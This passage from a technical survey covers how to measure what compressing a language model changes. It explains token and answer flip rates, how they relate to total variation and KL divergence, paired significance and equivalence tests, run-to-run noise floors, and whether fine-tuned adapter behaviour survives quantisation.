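| Llama 2 13B | 53.54% | +0.07 / 0.43% | −0.10 / 3.35% | −0.14 / 6.49% | −1.31 / 8.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17% | −0.01 / 0.26% | −0.55 / 3.32% | −0.45 / 4.26% | −0.78 / 5.65% |
| Yi 6B | 62.95% | +0.15 / 1.40% | 0.00 / 3.62% | −1.53 / 9.36% | −2.07 / 10.90% |
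| Yi 34B | 74.89% | +0.03 / 1.05% | +0.05 / 2.51% | −1.71 / 7.05% | −1.57 / 7.44% |

Only 8-bit GPTQ left nearly all answers unchanged. The other 8-bit schemes also round the model's intermediate values, and one of them, SmoothQuant, produced the highest flip rate on MMLU, 13.62% for Llama 2 7B. These percentages exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those changes would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%.

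Harder tests had more flips. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-bit copy of the Llama 2 70B pretrained model lost 0.3 points of accuracy, but 14.3% of its answers flipped. On an easier trivia test, 2.1% flipped. Like quantisation, removing layers and pruning with Wanda steadily increased flips while barely changing accuracy.

Wrong answers turn right almost as often as right answers turn wrong, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the correct option. This happens because the margin between the model's best two options is smaller when it is wrong, so its wrong answers change more often. Llama 2 70B's average margin on MMLU was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, and the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, about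 632 started right, and 32 of those became wrong. Of the other 368, 49 changed, and about 24 of those became right. The net loss was 8 questions, or 0.8 points.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even with very strong noise, because the increases and decreases cancelled out. But the share of tokens in the test text that matched the model's own choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

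Dutta and colleagues tested whether answer flips matter to users when accuracy holds, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marked out of 10. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression, 7.06 with 8-bit bitsandbytes and 7.02 with 4-bit. In response to one prompt for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included some from 1954. This is modest evidence, since some compressed copies of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, probably because of noise in GPT-4's marking. The researchers describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not cause visible harm in a given task.

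### From total variation to token flips

Reports on compressed models often give a divergence but no flip rate. Felicio asked how to convert one into the other, and measured both on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three kinds of pruning, layer removal, random noise in the weights, and quantisation of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results that a model reuses as it generates text. The measurements used five sets of text, covering school maths, knowledge questions and Wikipedia articles.

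The token flip rate was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.02 therefore suggests that about 2% of tokens flipped, whatever the compression method.

A simple case shows why the ratio might be near 1. Suppose only two tokens compete, and compression moves a small amount of probability, t, from one to the other in a random direction. The total variation is t. In half the cases, the move narrows the margin between them by 2t, which flips the top token if the margin was smaller than 2t. If margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share 2t of positions have a margin that small. Half of these flip, so the flip rate is also t.

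Real models differ from the simple case in two ways that roughly cancel. Small margins are more common, which adds flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but few flips. Felicio simulated random noise in the scores that a model converts to probabilities, and the simulation predicted the measured ratios with an average error of 4.2%.

A ratio near 1 is an observed pattern that no theorem guarantees. Compression methods disturb a model's choices much as random noise would, but a method that pushed every close choice in the same direction could produce a different ratio. The half-margin rule does give a strict upper limit on flips. Felicio checked this limit on 42 of the 54 model-corpus pairs and found that no copy exceeded it, though the typical copy had only 16% as many flips as the limit allows.

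### Why KL follows a square root

The square root of KL can also predict the number of flips. For a small compression error of size ε, the gap between the two most likely tokens shifts in proportion to ε, and so does the number of tokens that flip. KL is zero when the models are identical and positive otherwise, so its minimum is at ε = 0. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance, so KL grows as ε² and flips grow as √KL.

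In the close call, if compression moved 0.035 of probability instead of 0.07, total variation would halve, but KL would fall to about a quarter, from 0.0109 to 0.0027.

Felicio fitted flips as a power of KL for each combination of model and corpus, and found exponents between 0.46 and 0.58. Within one combination, very different compression methods fell on nearly the same curve. The relation held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covers most 4-bit models. It broke down completely at 2 bits, where rounding flipped 94% to 100% of the tokens.

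Because flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, reducing KL reduces flips by a smaller proportion. Felicio compared Gemma 3 models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding with ordinary Gemma 3 models rounded to the same format. The training reduced KL to 29–57% of the ordinary models' level, but flips only to 55–77%.

### Why KL values from different texts don't compare

The ratio of flip rate to √KL differs greatly between models and corpora, and ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across Felicio's 54 pairs. A mean KL of 0.01 nats, whose square root is 0.1, could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipping.

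Most of this variation arises because people average KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, while in the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero. Both texts have a mean KL of 0.01. But flips depend on the square root at each token, which averages 0.1 in the first text and only 4 × 0.5/100 = 0.02 in the second. The first text would therefore have about five times as many flips, despite having the same mean KL.

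Maths answers resemble the concentrated text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Felicio divided the mean of the square roots of the per-token divergences by the square root of their mean. This ratio would be 1 for the even text and 0.2 for the concentrated one, and it was 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.75 on Wikipedia text. Total variation can be averaged without this problem because it is already proportional to ε at each token.

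The practical cost is that a reader comparing two reports may pick the wrong model. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the one with more flips had the lower divergence:

| Pairs compared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same corpus | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different corpora | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Across models and corpora | 10.8% | 1.3% |

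KL is a reliable ranking of how many tokens flipped as long as the model and text stay the same.

### Where the predictions failed

Felicio also ran two pre-registered tests, which means fixing the predictions before collecting the data. One used a new corpus of Python code with eight models from the main study. The other used three new models on four corpora, and included released compressed models and software that really computes in low precision. (The main study only simulated compression.)

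| Prediction | Code, eight earlier models | Four corpora, three new models |
|---|---|---|
| Flips grow roughly as √KL | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 model–corpus pairs |
| The median ratio of flips to total variation stays in a set range | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 pairs |
| At least 90% of copies have a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 | – | 10 of 12 pairs |
| Released and low-precision models have a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 | – | 37 of 38 copies |
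| Total variation predicts flips on another corpus to within 10% | – | 2 of 3 models |
| Every compression method stays within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 | – |
| The concentration of KL predicts its conversion factor to within 15% | 3 of 8 | – |

(A further prediction, about the relation between KL and total variation at single tokens, held for four of the eight models on code.)

Total variation passed its test on code, but the range set in advance was wide, from 0.76 to 1.29. The observed ratios, 0.98 to 1.05, are better evidence than the pass itself. The shared KL curve failed, but only 38% of the original pairs would have met the same standard. Even so, compression methods deviated much further from a common curve on code than before, by up to 43%. When Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation, the median deviation was 2.7%, compared with 7.5% for KL.

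Total variation also failed some tests on the new models. On code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. For Mistral-Nemo, predictions from one corpus to another were off by 15.6% using total variation, compared with 52% using KL. The tests provide little evidence about 8-bit floating-point models, because 10 of those 12 runs produced invalid numbers and Felicio excluded them.

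Speculative decoding provided another test. It speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a larger one keep those that match its own choices. Total variation predicted the share of drafted tokens that the larger model kept, with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. The errors for KL were 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and about 18% to 22% on code.

Felicio did not test compressed adapters or fine-tuning in general, and warns against assuming the ratio applies to them. For a compressed adapter, counting the flips is safer than inferring them from total variation.

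### When total variation and answer flips part

The ratio near 1 compares total variation and token flips at the same positions. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (September 2026) show how much total variation and answer flips can differ when they aren't measured at the same positions. They tested five pretrained models on four benchmarks, at 16 bits and in five compressed formats from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. They measured total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence over the whole vocabulary, but only at the end of each prompt. They scored the answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the complete answer options.

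Total variation differed sharply between two 4-bit formats with nearly the same accuracy. Q4_0 gives all weights the same precision, while Q4_K keeps more bits for sensitive parts of the model. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 32.1% on MMLU with Q4_0 and 32.2% with Q4_K, but total variation was 0.221 with Q4_0 and 0.055 with Q4_K. The flip rates were much closer, at 2.94% and 2.48%.

Some results were more extreme:

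| Model and format | Test | Accuracy | Total variation | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 2-bit (Q2_K) | CausalBench | 50.1% → 50.1% | 0.262 | 0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 2-bit (Q2_K) | BoolQ | 44.3% → 62.2% | 0.262 | 72.29% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit (Q4_0) | CausalBench | 53.7% → 48.9% | 0.030 | 78.47% |

On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, LLaMA gave one answer to every question, both before and after compression, so no answers flipped. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, the compressed copy's accuracy rose by 18 points to 62.2%, but this is exactly the score for answering "true" every time, and the copy had apparently stopped telling the questions apart. Mistral's many flips at a total variation of 0.030 could come from a small, consistent shift towards one answer on questions where the top answers were all almost equally likely, but not from random noise.

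Qamar and colleagues add evidence that a model's output distribution can change while its accuracy stays the same, and that the compression format matters. They don't give a divergence threshold below which a model is safe to use, but their data are a good reason to measure divergence on the answer itself.

### Large changes and harmful changes

A divergence or flip rate measures how much a model changed. It doesn't give the direction of the change. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two with a simple identity:

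new score = old score + (gains − losses)/N

Gains are wrong answers that became right, losses are right answers that became wrong, and N is the number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, 30 gains and 70 losses lower the score by 4 percentage points.

A higher KL went with a lower average score on a range of tests, both among 28 compressed copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and among 41 copies of Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model for code. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if the copy with the highest KL had the lowest score and so on in exact reverse order, was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Heavily damaged copies caused most of this correlation. Among copies that kept at least 99% of the original score, it was only −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. KL still tended to be higher when more answers had flipped.

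KL was no better at predicting success on individual problems. When only one of two Qwen copies solved a coding problem, it was the copy with the lower KL on that problem 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as KL rises, even for small changes, which seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues. That experiment added increasing noise to each model's weights, while Nikolić and colleagues compared copies from different publishers made with different recipes, which is closer to the choice an engineer faces. Their near-original groups had only 18 and 22 copies, so they could have missed a weak relation. KL is still useful for rejecting badly damaged copies, but a small difference in KL between two good copies is a poor reason to prefer either.

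Felicio gives a clearer example from Gemma-3-4B. Two pruned copies had the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by removing the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8 points.

### What happens in long answers

Under teacher forcing, the compressed model predicts each token from the reference model's text, but in normal use it continues from its own output. The 5.70-bit Qwen model mentioned earlier had a flip rate of 1.9%. If flips were independent, it would have about a 50% chance of matching the original for 36 tokens (0.981³⁶ ≈ 0.50) and almost no chance for 500. Real flips tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide.

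The two versions' outputs can diverge much sooner. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), low- and high-precision versions of a small model each generated their own answers to 150 problems, and the median position of the first differing token was 2. Most answers diverged where the low-precision version's predictions were unusually uncertain.

An early split isn't necessarily harmful, because the new wording may be just as good. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes how it can become harmful. Every later prediction combines the rounding error with the effect of a different preceding text, so deviations can build up until the model repeats itself or has trouble finishing. A teacher-forced test can't detect this build-up, because it restores the original text after every token. The 5.70-bit Qwen test was teacher-forced, so it can't show whether errors compound, although the paper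 takes the even spread of flips over the answers as confirmation that they don't.

Compression can also lengthen a model's reasoning without making its answers less accurate. The same paper measured how much text Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning about GSM8K problems. A plain 4-bit copy generated 2.9% more than the original and scored slightly higher, 94.6% against 94.1%. The 5.70-bit copy generated no more than the original.

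One cause may be that flips fall on words that redirect the reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared 16-bit models with 3-bit copies on maths problems, given the same preceding text. KL was highest where the 3-bit copy chose words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", many of which start a new line of reasoning. Averaging KL over all positions gives these words the same weight as any other token.

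The choice of text matters here too. *RATIO* (2026) reverses the usual set-up by having the quantised model write the answers and then computing both models' predictions on that text. This shows how the models differ in the situations the quantised model reaches, including loops and dead ends that never occur in the reference model's answers.

### A procedure for measuring the change

For most purposes, the best text to measure on is the reference model's own answers to prompts from the task it was fine-tuned for. Felicio used 256 prompts for the code test. Reading some of the answers first is worthwhile, because a model that always picks its most probable token can get stuck in a loop. When Felicio had models continue raw Wikipedia text, some repeated themselves so much that the conversion from KL to flips was off by a factor of ten.

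The compressed model should read the full prompt, but only the answer tokens should count towards the averages. Nikolić and colleagues point out that the result is otherwise diluted by prompt tokens, which the model never has to write. Storing the full distribution for their Qwen model takes about 485KB per position, and keeping only the 60 most probable tokens reduces this to 480 bytes. Felicio kept 64 and grouped the rest together, which lowered the measured total variation by a median of 0.1%.

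Numerical precision matters when the two models are very similar. With 16-bit outputs, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of positions in Felicio's data, and at up to 6.2% for some models and texts. Ties can create or hide flips, so Felicio recommends computing the final layer in 32 bits. Yang, Tang and colleagues found in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) that the standard KL functions in PyTorch, the most common library for this work, lose accuracy when two distributions nearly coincide. In 16-bit arithmetic, over 85% of results for simple distributions were at least 1% off when the true KL was near 0.001. Replacing negative results with zero, the usual advice, hides the error. They recommend calculating KL directly from the scores the model produces before converting them to probabilities.

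The right statistic depends on the question:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Will stored outputs or regression tests still match? | Token flip rate on the task's own prompts |
| Did any decisions change? | Answer flips, with gains and losses listed separately |
| How does the change compare with results on other models or texts? | Mean total variation, separately for each text |
| Which copies of one model stayed closest to it on one text? | Token flip rate, total variation or KL |
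| Are long answers still sound? | Final answers, length and repetition when the compressed model writes freely |

When both models are available, counting token flips takes no more compute than calculating a divergence, and the result is easier to interpret. If a fine-tuned classifier answers with one word, token flips at that word show almost everything that changed. The free-running test matters most for a model that writes long solutions, and it needs repeated runs because sampled answers vary even without compression.

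## Telling a compression effect from noise

A compressed model can score differently from its reference model for reasons unrelated to compression. A test contains only a sample of possible questions, and the lower-scoring model might have scored higher on a different sample. Even an unchanged model can give different answers when it is run again or on other hardware. Statistical tests can account for the choice of questions, but only repeated runs can measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary.

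### Pairing the answers by question

Suppose a reference model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its compressed copy answers 775. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/1000 + 0.775 × 0.225/1000) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the loss would be 2.5 ± 3.6 points and could easily be chance.

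But both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so much of this uncertainty cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each question separately. With b losses and c gains among N questions, the net change is (c − b)/N and its standard error is

√[((b + c)/N − ((c − b)/N)²)/N]

If the copy has 45 losses and 20 gains, the standard error is only 0.8 points, and the 95% interval for the net loss runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points. If it has 30 of each, the net change is zero, with a 95% interval of ±1.5 points.

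McNemar's test uses only the questions that flipped. If compression had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability that 65 tosses split at least as unevenly as 45 to 20 is 0.0026, well below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the loss is significant. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) prefer two less conservative versions of the test. Both give a similar probability here, about 0.0019.

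Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of the test, which tests only for losses, to compressed models. It can detect small effects. For example, storing the KV cache in 8 bits lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, a significant loss (p = 0.025). They also test the worst benchmark separately, correcting for having picked the worst. One 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.11 points overall, which was not significant, but its loss on the worst benchmark was significant (p = 0.014).

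### When is a difference small enough?

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe mistaking a non-significant result for equivalence as among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as some tolerance, then checks whether the data rule this out. The standard procedure is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests", which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for general use. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the tolerance, and the other does the same for a gain. With a 5% error rate for each test, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval, 1.645 standard errors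 each way, lies within the tolerance.

Here are four results, with a tolerance of 2 points:

| Questions | Losses | Gains | Net change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 0.0 | −1.3 to +1.3 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 45 | 20 | −2.5 | −3.8 to −1.2 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 | −4.0 to +4.0 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 130 | 70 | −0.6 | −0.8 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

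The third test was too small to settle anything. In the fourth, the loss is real but small enough to accept.

The tolerance should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, chosen before seeing the results. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100 mm scale for back pain, the smallest important difference is 9 mm, the change at which patients start to say they feel "slightly better". If a safety judge screens 10,000 conversations a day and the staff can cope with fewer than 100 extra mistakes, the tolerance is 1 point. The first copy in the table would then fail, since its interval reaches 1.3 points. Someone who would welcome any improvement needs only the test for losses.

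If individual decisions matter, flips need their own limit, because gains and losses cancel out in overall accuracy. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested a 4-bit copy on 31,275 questions. Its accuracy changed by only 0.02 points, although 436 answers got worse and 430 got better.

### How many questions are enough?

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides a formula for the number of questions an equivalence test needs when the true difference is zero:

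n = ((1.645 + 0.84) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of answers that flip and m is the tolerance. The 0.84 gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing. Demonstrating equivalence requires passing both, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Raising it to the intended 80% requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which takes about 1.4 times as many questions. If the true difference isn't zero, even more are needed.

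To estimate typical flip rates, Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. At the median flip rate and a tolerance of 2 points, the requirements are:

| Test | Median flip rate | Questions for a 60% chance | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
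| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All tests combined | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so even the full test gives less than an 80% chance at the typical flip rate. A tolerance of 1 point would require four times as many questions. A benchmark's difficulty matters little in itself. GPQA, for example, is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions because fewer of its answers flip.

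Most of the public comparisons were inconclusive. Among older quantised models from the open-source community, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points and 26.5% showed a significant difference. For newer models from one company, 17.2% showed equivalence and 6.1% showed a significant difference.

Skipping questions that rarely flip saves computation. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a 12,032-question test but kept 89% of the flips caused by an 8-bit KV cache. The tolerance still has to apply to accuracy on the full test, because dropping stable questions magnifies every difference in accuracy.

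### An audit of published claims

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performed about as well as its original. They came from seven research papers, seven official model cards or blogs, and three vendors' documents. Singh excluded one claim because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source.

None of the remaining 16 sources declared a tolerance in advance or released its answers to each question on the relevant tests. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible". Five claims were impossible to assess, mostly because the source left out basic information such as the number of questions.

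For the other 11, Singh applied a tolerance of 2 points and estimated the flip rates from the public comparisons. Ten had used enough questions, even if flips were more common than usual. The GPTQ paper was borderline, because it used 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010. These requirements come from the formula with a 60% chance of success, so the count of ten may be too high.

The audit found no claim false, but it didn't confirm any either. A large enough test can support a claim of equivalence only if someone runs the paired comparison, which outsiders can't do without the individual answers. The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. An earlier version of the audit set the tolerance for each source at the largest difference measured in that source, and four claims fell short. Singh withdrew that result because nobody had chosen those differences as tolerances.

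### Correctness agreement

*The Illusion of Equivalency* uses the name correctness agreement for the share of questions that both models get right. If both models score 60%, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Together with the two accuracies, it gives the flip rate:

flip rate = reference accuracy + compressed accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

The measure is easy to misread on its own, because even a perfect copy of a model that scores 60% has an agreement of only 60%. The paper misreads its best result, an agreement of 68.2% for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on ARC, a science test. It subtracts this from 100% to get a flip rate of 31.8%. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so the correct flip rate is 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%.

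Even the 15.4% figure may not be due to compression. Mistral's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.0% at 8 bits but was still 71.2% at 4 bits. Another model, Vicuna-7B, rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits and then stayed almost level. Rounding error should grow as the number of bits falls, and the 8-bit GPTQ copies that Dutta and colleagues tested gave nearly all the same answers as the originals. If the researchers ran the original models differently from the compressed ones, that would explain the sudden changes at 8 bits, although the paper mentions no such difference.

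### The noise floor

An unchanged model can change some of its answers between runs, even with identical settings. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on the hardware, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and the batch (the requests the engine processes together). The differences are usually tiny, but they can change an answer when two options are nearly tied.

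The noise floor is the flip rate that such changes cause without compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it for two models that choose from a fixed list of options. They used two engines, llama.cpp and vLLM, alongside a standard library called transformers. Out of 2,400 decisions, these numbers changed:

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
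| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, 8-bit (FP8), vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit (NVFP4), vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits (Q8_0), llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits (FP8), vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (Q4_K_M), llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (NVFP4), vLLM | 139 | 136 |

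Only the excess over the floor counts as an effect of compression. For the 9B model, FP8 changed 51 decisions and restarting the FP8 copy changed 5, so the excess is 46 decisions, or 1.9%. The subtraction doesn't show which 46 they were. Changing the engine along with the format changed 47 decisions, fewer than changing the format alone. The effects don't simply add up, so both models should run on the same engine.

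Small differences have more chances to affect the result when answers are longer. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,380 maths, knowledge and coding questions. Restarting the model changed the text of 24.6% of its answers and flipped 1.38% of the grades between right and wrong. Sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. An 8-bit KV cache flipped 3.36%, and about half of those flips were in excess of the reordering rate. Accuracy with the 8-bit cache still passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 1 point.

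Batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, can remove this noise. With them, restarting or reordering changed no text in Rane's tests, but the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of grades. The cache's accuracy result became inconclusive, with a 90% interval of −1.02 to +0.11 points. The kernels made the model about 4% slower.

Without such kernels, a single repeat gives a poor estimate of the noise floor. Pairs of Rane's restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions, and an unchanged model failed the test when the floor was set from the pair that differed least. Rane recommends running the reference model at least three times, with the questions reordered in some runs.

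The noise floor also varies too much between models to borrow from another study. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning the model flipped 1.3% of answers and using a different engine flipped 2.8%, while quantising it flipped 4.5% to 12.6%. But in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Khan and Tiwari changed the batch size and row order for a small 32-bit model, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. Probabilities can still shift when the decision stays the same. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), Kasa, Kasa and Negi found that changing the batch size changed no labels in 32-bit classifiers, but in a 16-bit format it shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points.

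Some differences between engines are too large to treat as ordinary noise. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K. It scored 78.5% with the transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama, while three other engines came within 0.3 points of the higher score. They trace such gaps partly to default settings that users can correct. If evaluators included these gaps in the noise floor, they could mistake serious damage from compression for noise. Scoring rules need the same care. Singh raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% just by changing how the software extracted answers from the same text.

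Compression can add randomness because methods such as GPTQ and AWQ depend on a sample of text. Singh drew five samples from the same source and used each to make one 4-bit copy of each model with GPTQ and one with AWQ. Which method scored higher depended on the sample in five of eight combinations of model and test. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the two methods' average scores differed by 0.58 points, but the scores of the GPTQ copies varied by 4.8 points. Comparing one copy from each method is therefore not enough to choose between them.

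## Checking that the fine-tuned behaviour survives

A compressed model can lose most of what fine-tuning added and still do well on general tests, because the base model already had the general ability. Checking whether the fine-tuning survived therefore requires comparing the base model, the reference model and the compressed copy on the fine-tuning task.

### Retained gain and behavioural rate

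David and colleagues compare the three models' losses on held-out examples, which training did not use:

retained gain = (base loss − compressed loss) / (base loss − reference loss)

The result is 0 if the compressed copy is only as good as the base model, and 1 if it is as good as the reference model. It is negative if the copy is worse than the base model, and above 1 if compression makes the copy better than the reference model, as it did for some adapters trained on deliberately corrupted data.

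The behavioural rate, R*(0.90), is the smallest size, in bits per value, at which a compressed adapter keeps at least 90% of the gain. This size is the total number of bits in the compressed file, including scales and other decoding information, divided by the number of values in the original adapter. The rate can be below 1 because the compressor may drop part of the adapter.

Suppose the base model has a loss of 1.20 and the adapter lowers it to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. Four compressed copies of the adapter give these results:

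| Bits per value | Loss | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.804 | 0.396/0.40 = 99% |
| 1.0 | 0.820 | 0.380/0.40 = 95% |
| 0.75 | 0.836 | 0.364/0.40 = 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.300/0.40 = 75% |

The behavioural rate is 0.75 bits per value. This is an upper limit on the rate needed to preserve the behaviour, since a better compression method might keep 90% of the gain in a smaller file.

The same calculation works with accuracy, but it is unreliable when fine-tuning raised accuracy only slightly. Suppose a test measures the effect of compression to within 1.6 percentage points. If fine-tuning raised accuracy by 61.5 points, the uncertainty is less than 3% of the gain. If it raised accuracy by 5 points, the uncertainty is 32% of the gain, and the test can't distinguish a compressed copy that kept the whole gain from one that lost a quarter of it.

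The formula is simplest when only the adapter changes. An engineer who merges the adapter and compresses the whole model should compress the base model in the same way. The difference in performance between the two compressed models is the part of the fine-tuning gain that survived, separate from any general damage from compression.

### When lower weight error keeps less behaviour

Most compression methods try to keep either the weights or the layer outputs close to the original. Closeness of weights can be a very poor guide to behaviour. David and colleagues showed this with a maths adapter for Mistral-7B that raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, by 61.5 points:

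| Compression method | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding that allows exact zeros | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Lowest weight error, may delete rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Uniform, 1-bit, no zeros | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Lowest weight error, must keep rows | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform, 2-bit, no zeros | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Uniform, 4-bit, no zeros | 3.39 | 0.11 | 101% |

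The method that kept only 3% of the gain minimised weight error by giving some rows of the adapter's matrices more bits than others. Near one bit per value, it saved bits by deleting whole rows. Deleting a row of small values adds little to the weight error, but some of those rows mattered to the model's answers. When the researchers prevented deletion, it kept 86% of the gain, as much as uniform rounding. Rounding with exact zeros had a much larger weight error than either, yet it kept 61%.

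A similar failure can happen when the whole model is compressed. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on dialogues in a distinctive style, then graded its style from 0 to 2. The base model scored 0.215 and the fine-tuned model 1.709. Plain 8-bit floating-point quantisation lowered the score to 1.081, keeping 58% of the gain. The researchers then searched for the quantisation scales with the lowest weight error. The error fell by 41%, but the style score dropped to 0.260, keeping only 3% of the gain.

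Small updates are easy to lose this way, because rounding can erase a change smaller than a quantisation step. Yu and colleagues therefore searched instead for the scales that most often preserved the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each weight from its value in the base model. The best of these searches raised the style score to 1.718, slightly above the uncompressed model's score. The score for general ability stayed between 1.38 and 1.57 in all these versions, so a general test would not have revealed the loss of style.

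This may be an unusually severe case because DeepSeek released the base model in an 8-bit format, so its weights already lay on an 8-bit grid. A search for low weight error could have found nearly the same grid again and rounded the small updates away. The experiment covers only one model and one small dataset.

### Why the direction of an error matters

Let e be the list of errors that compression makes in the adapter's values. For small errors, the change in loss is approximately

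gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where g contains the slopes of the loss and H its second derivatives, or curvature. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the slopes are zero and only the second term remains:

D ≈ ½ eᵀHe

If two weights each multiply an input of 1 and feed the same output, and the loss is half the squared error in that output, then every entry of H is 1 and the formula becomes ½(e₁ + e₂)². Errors of +0.1 and +0.1 raise the loss by ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Errors of +0.3 and −0.3 are three times as large but leave the loss unchanged, because they cancel in the output.

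Ordinary weight error, e₁² + e₂², does not account for this. It ranks compressed copies in the same order as the formula only if the loss is equally sensitive in every direction the errors can take.

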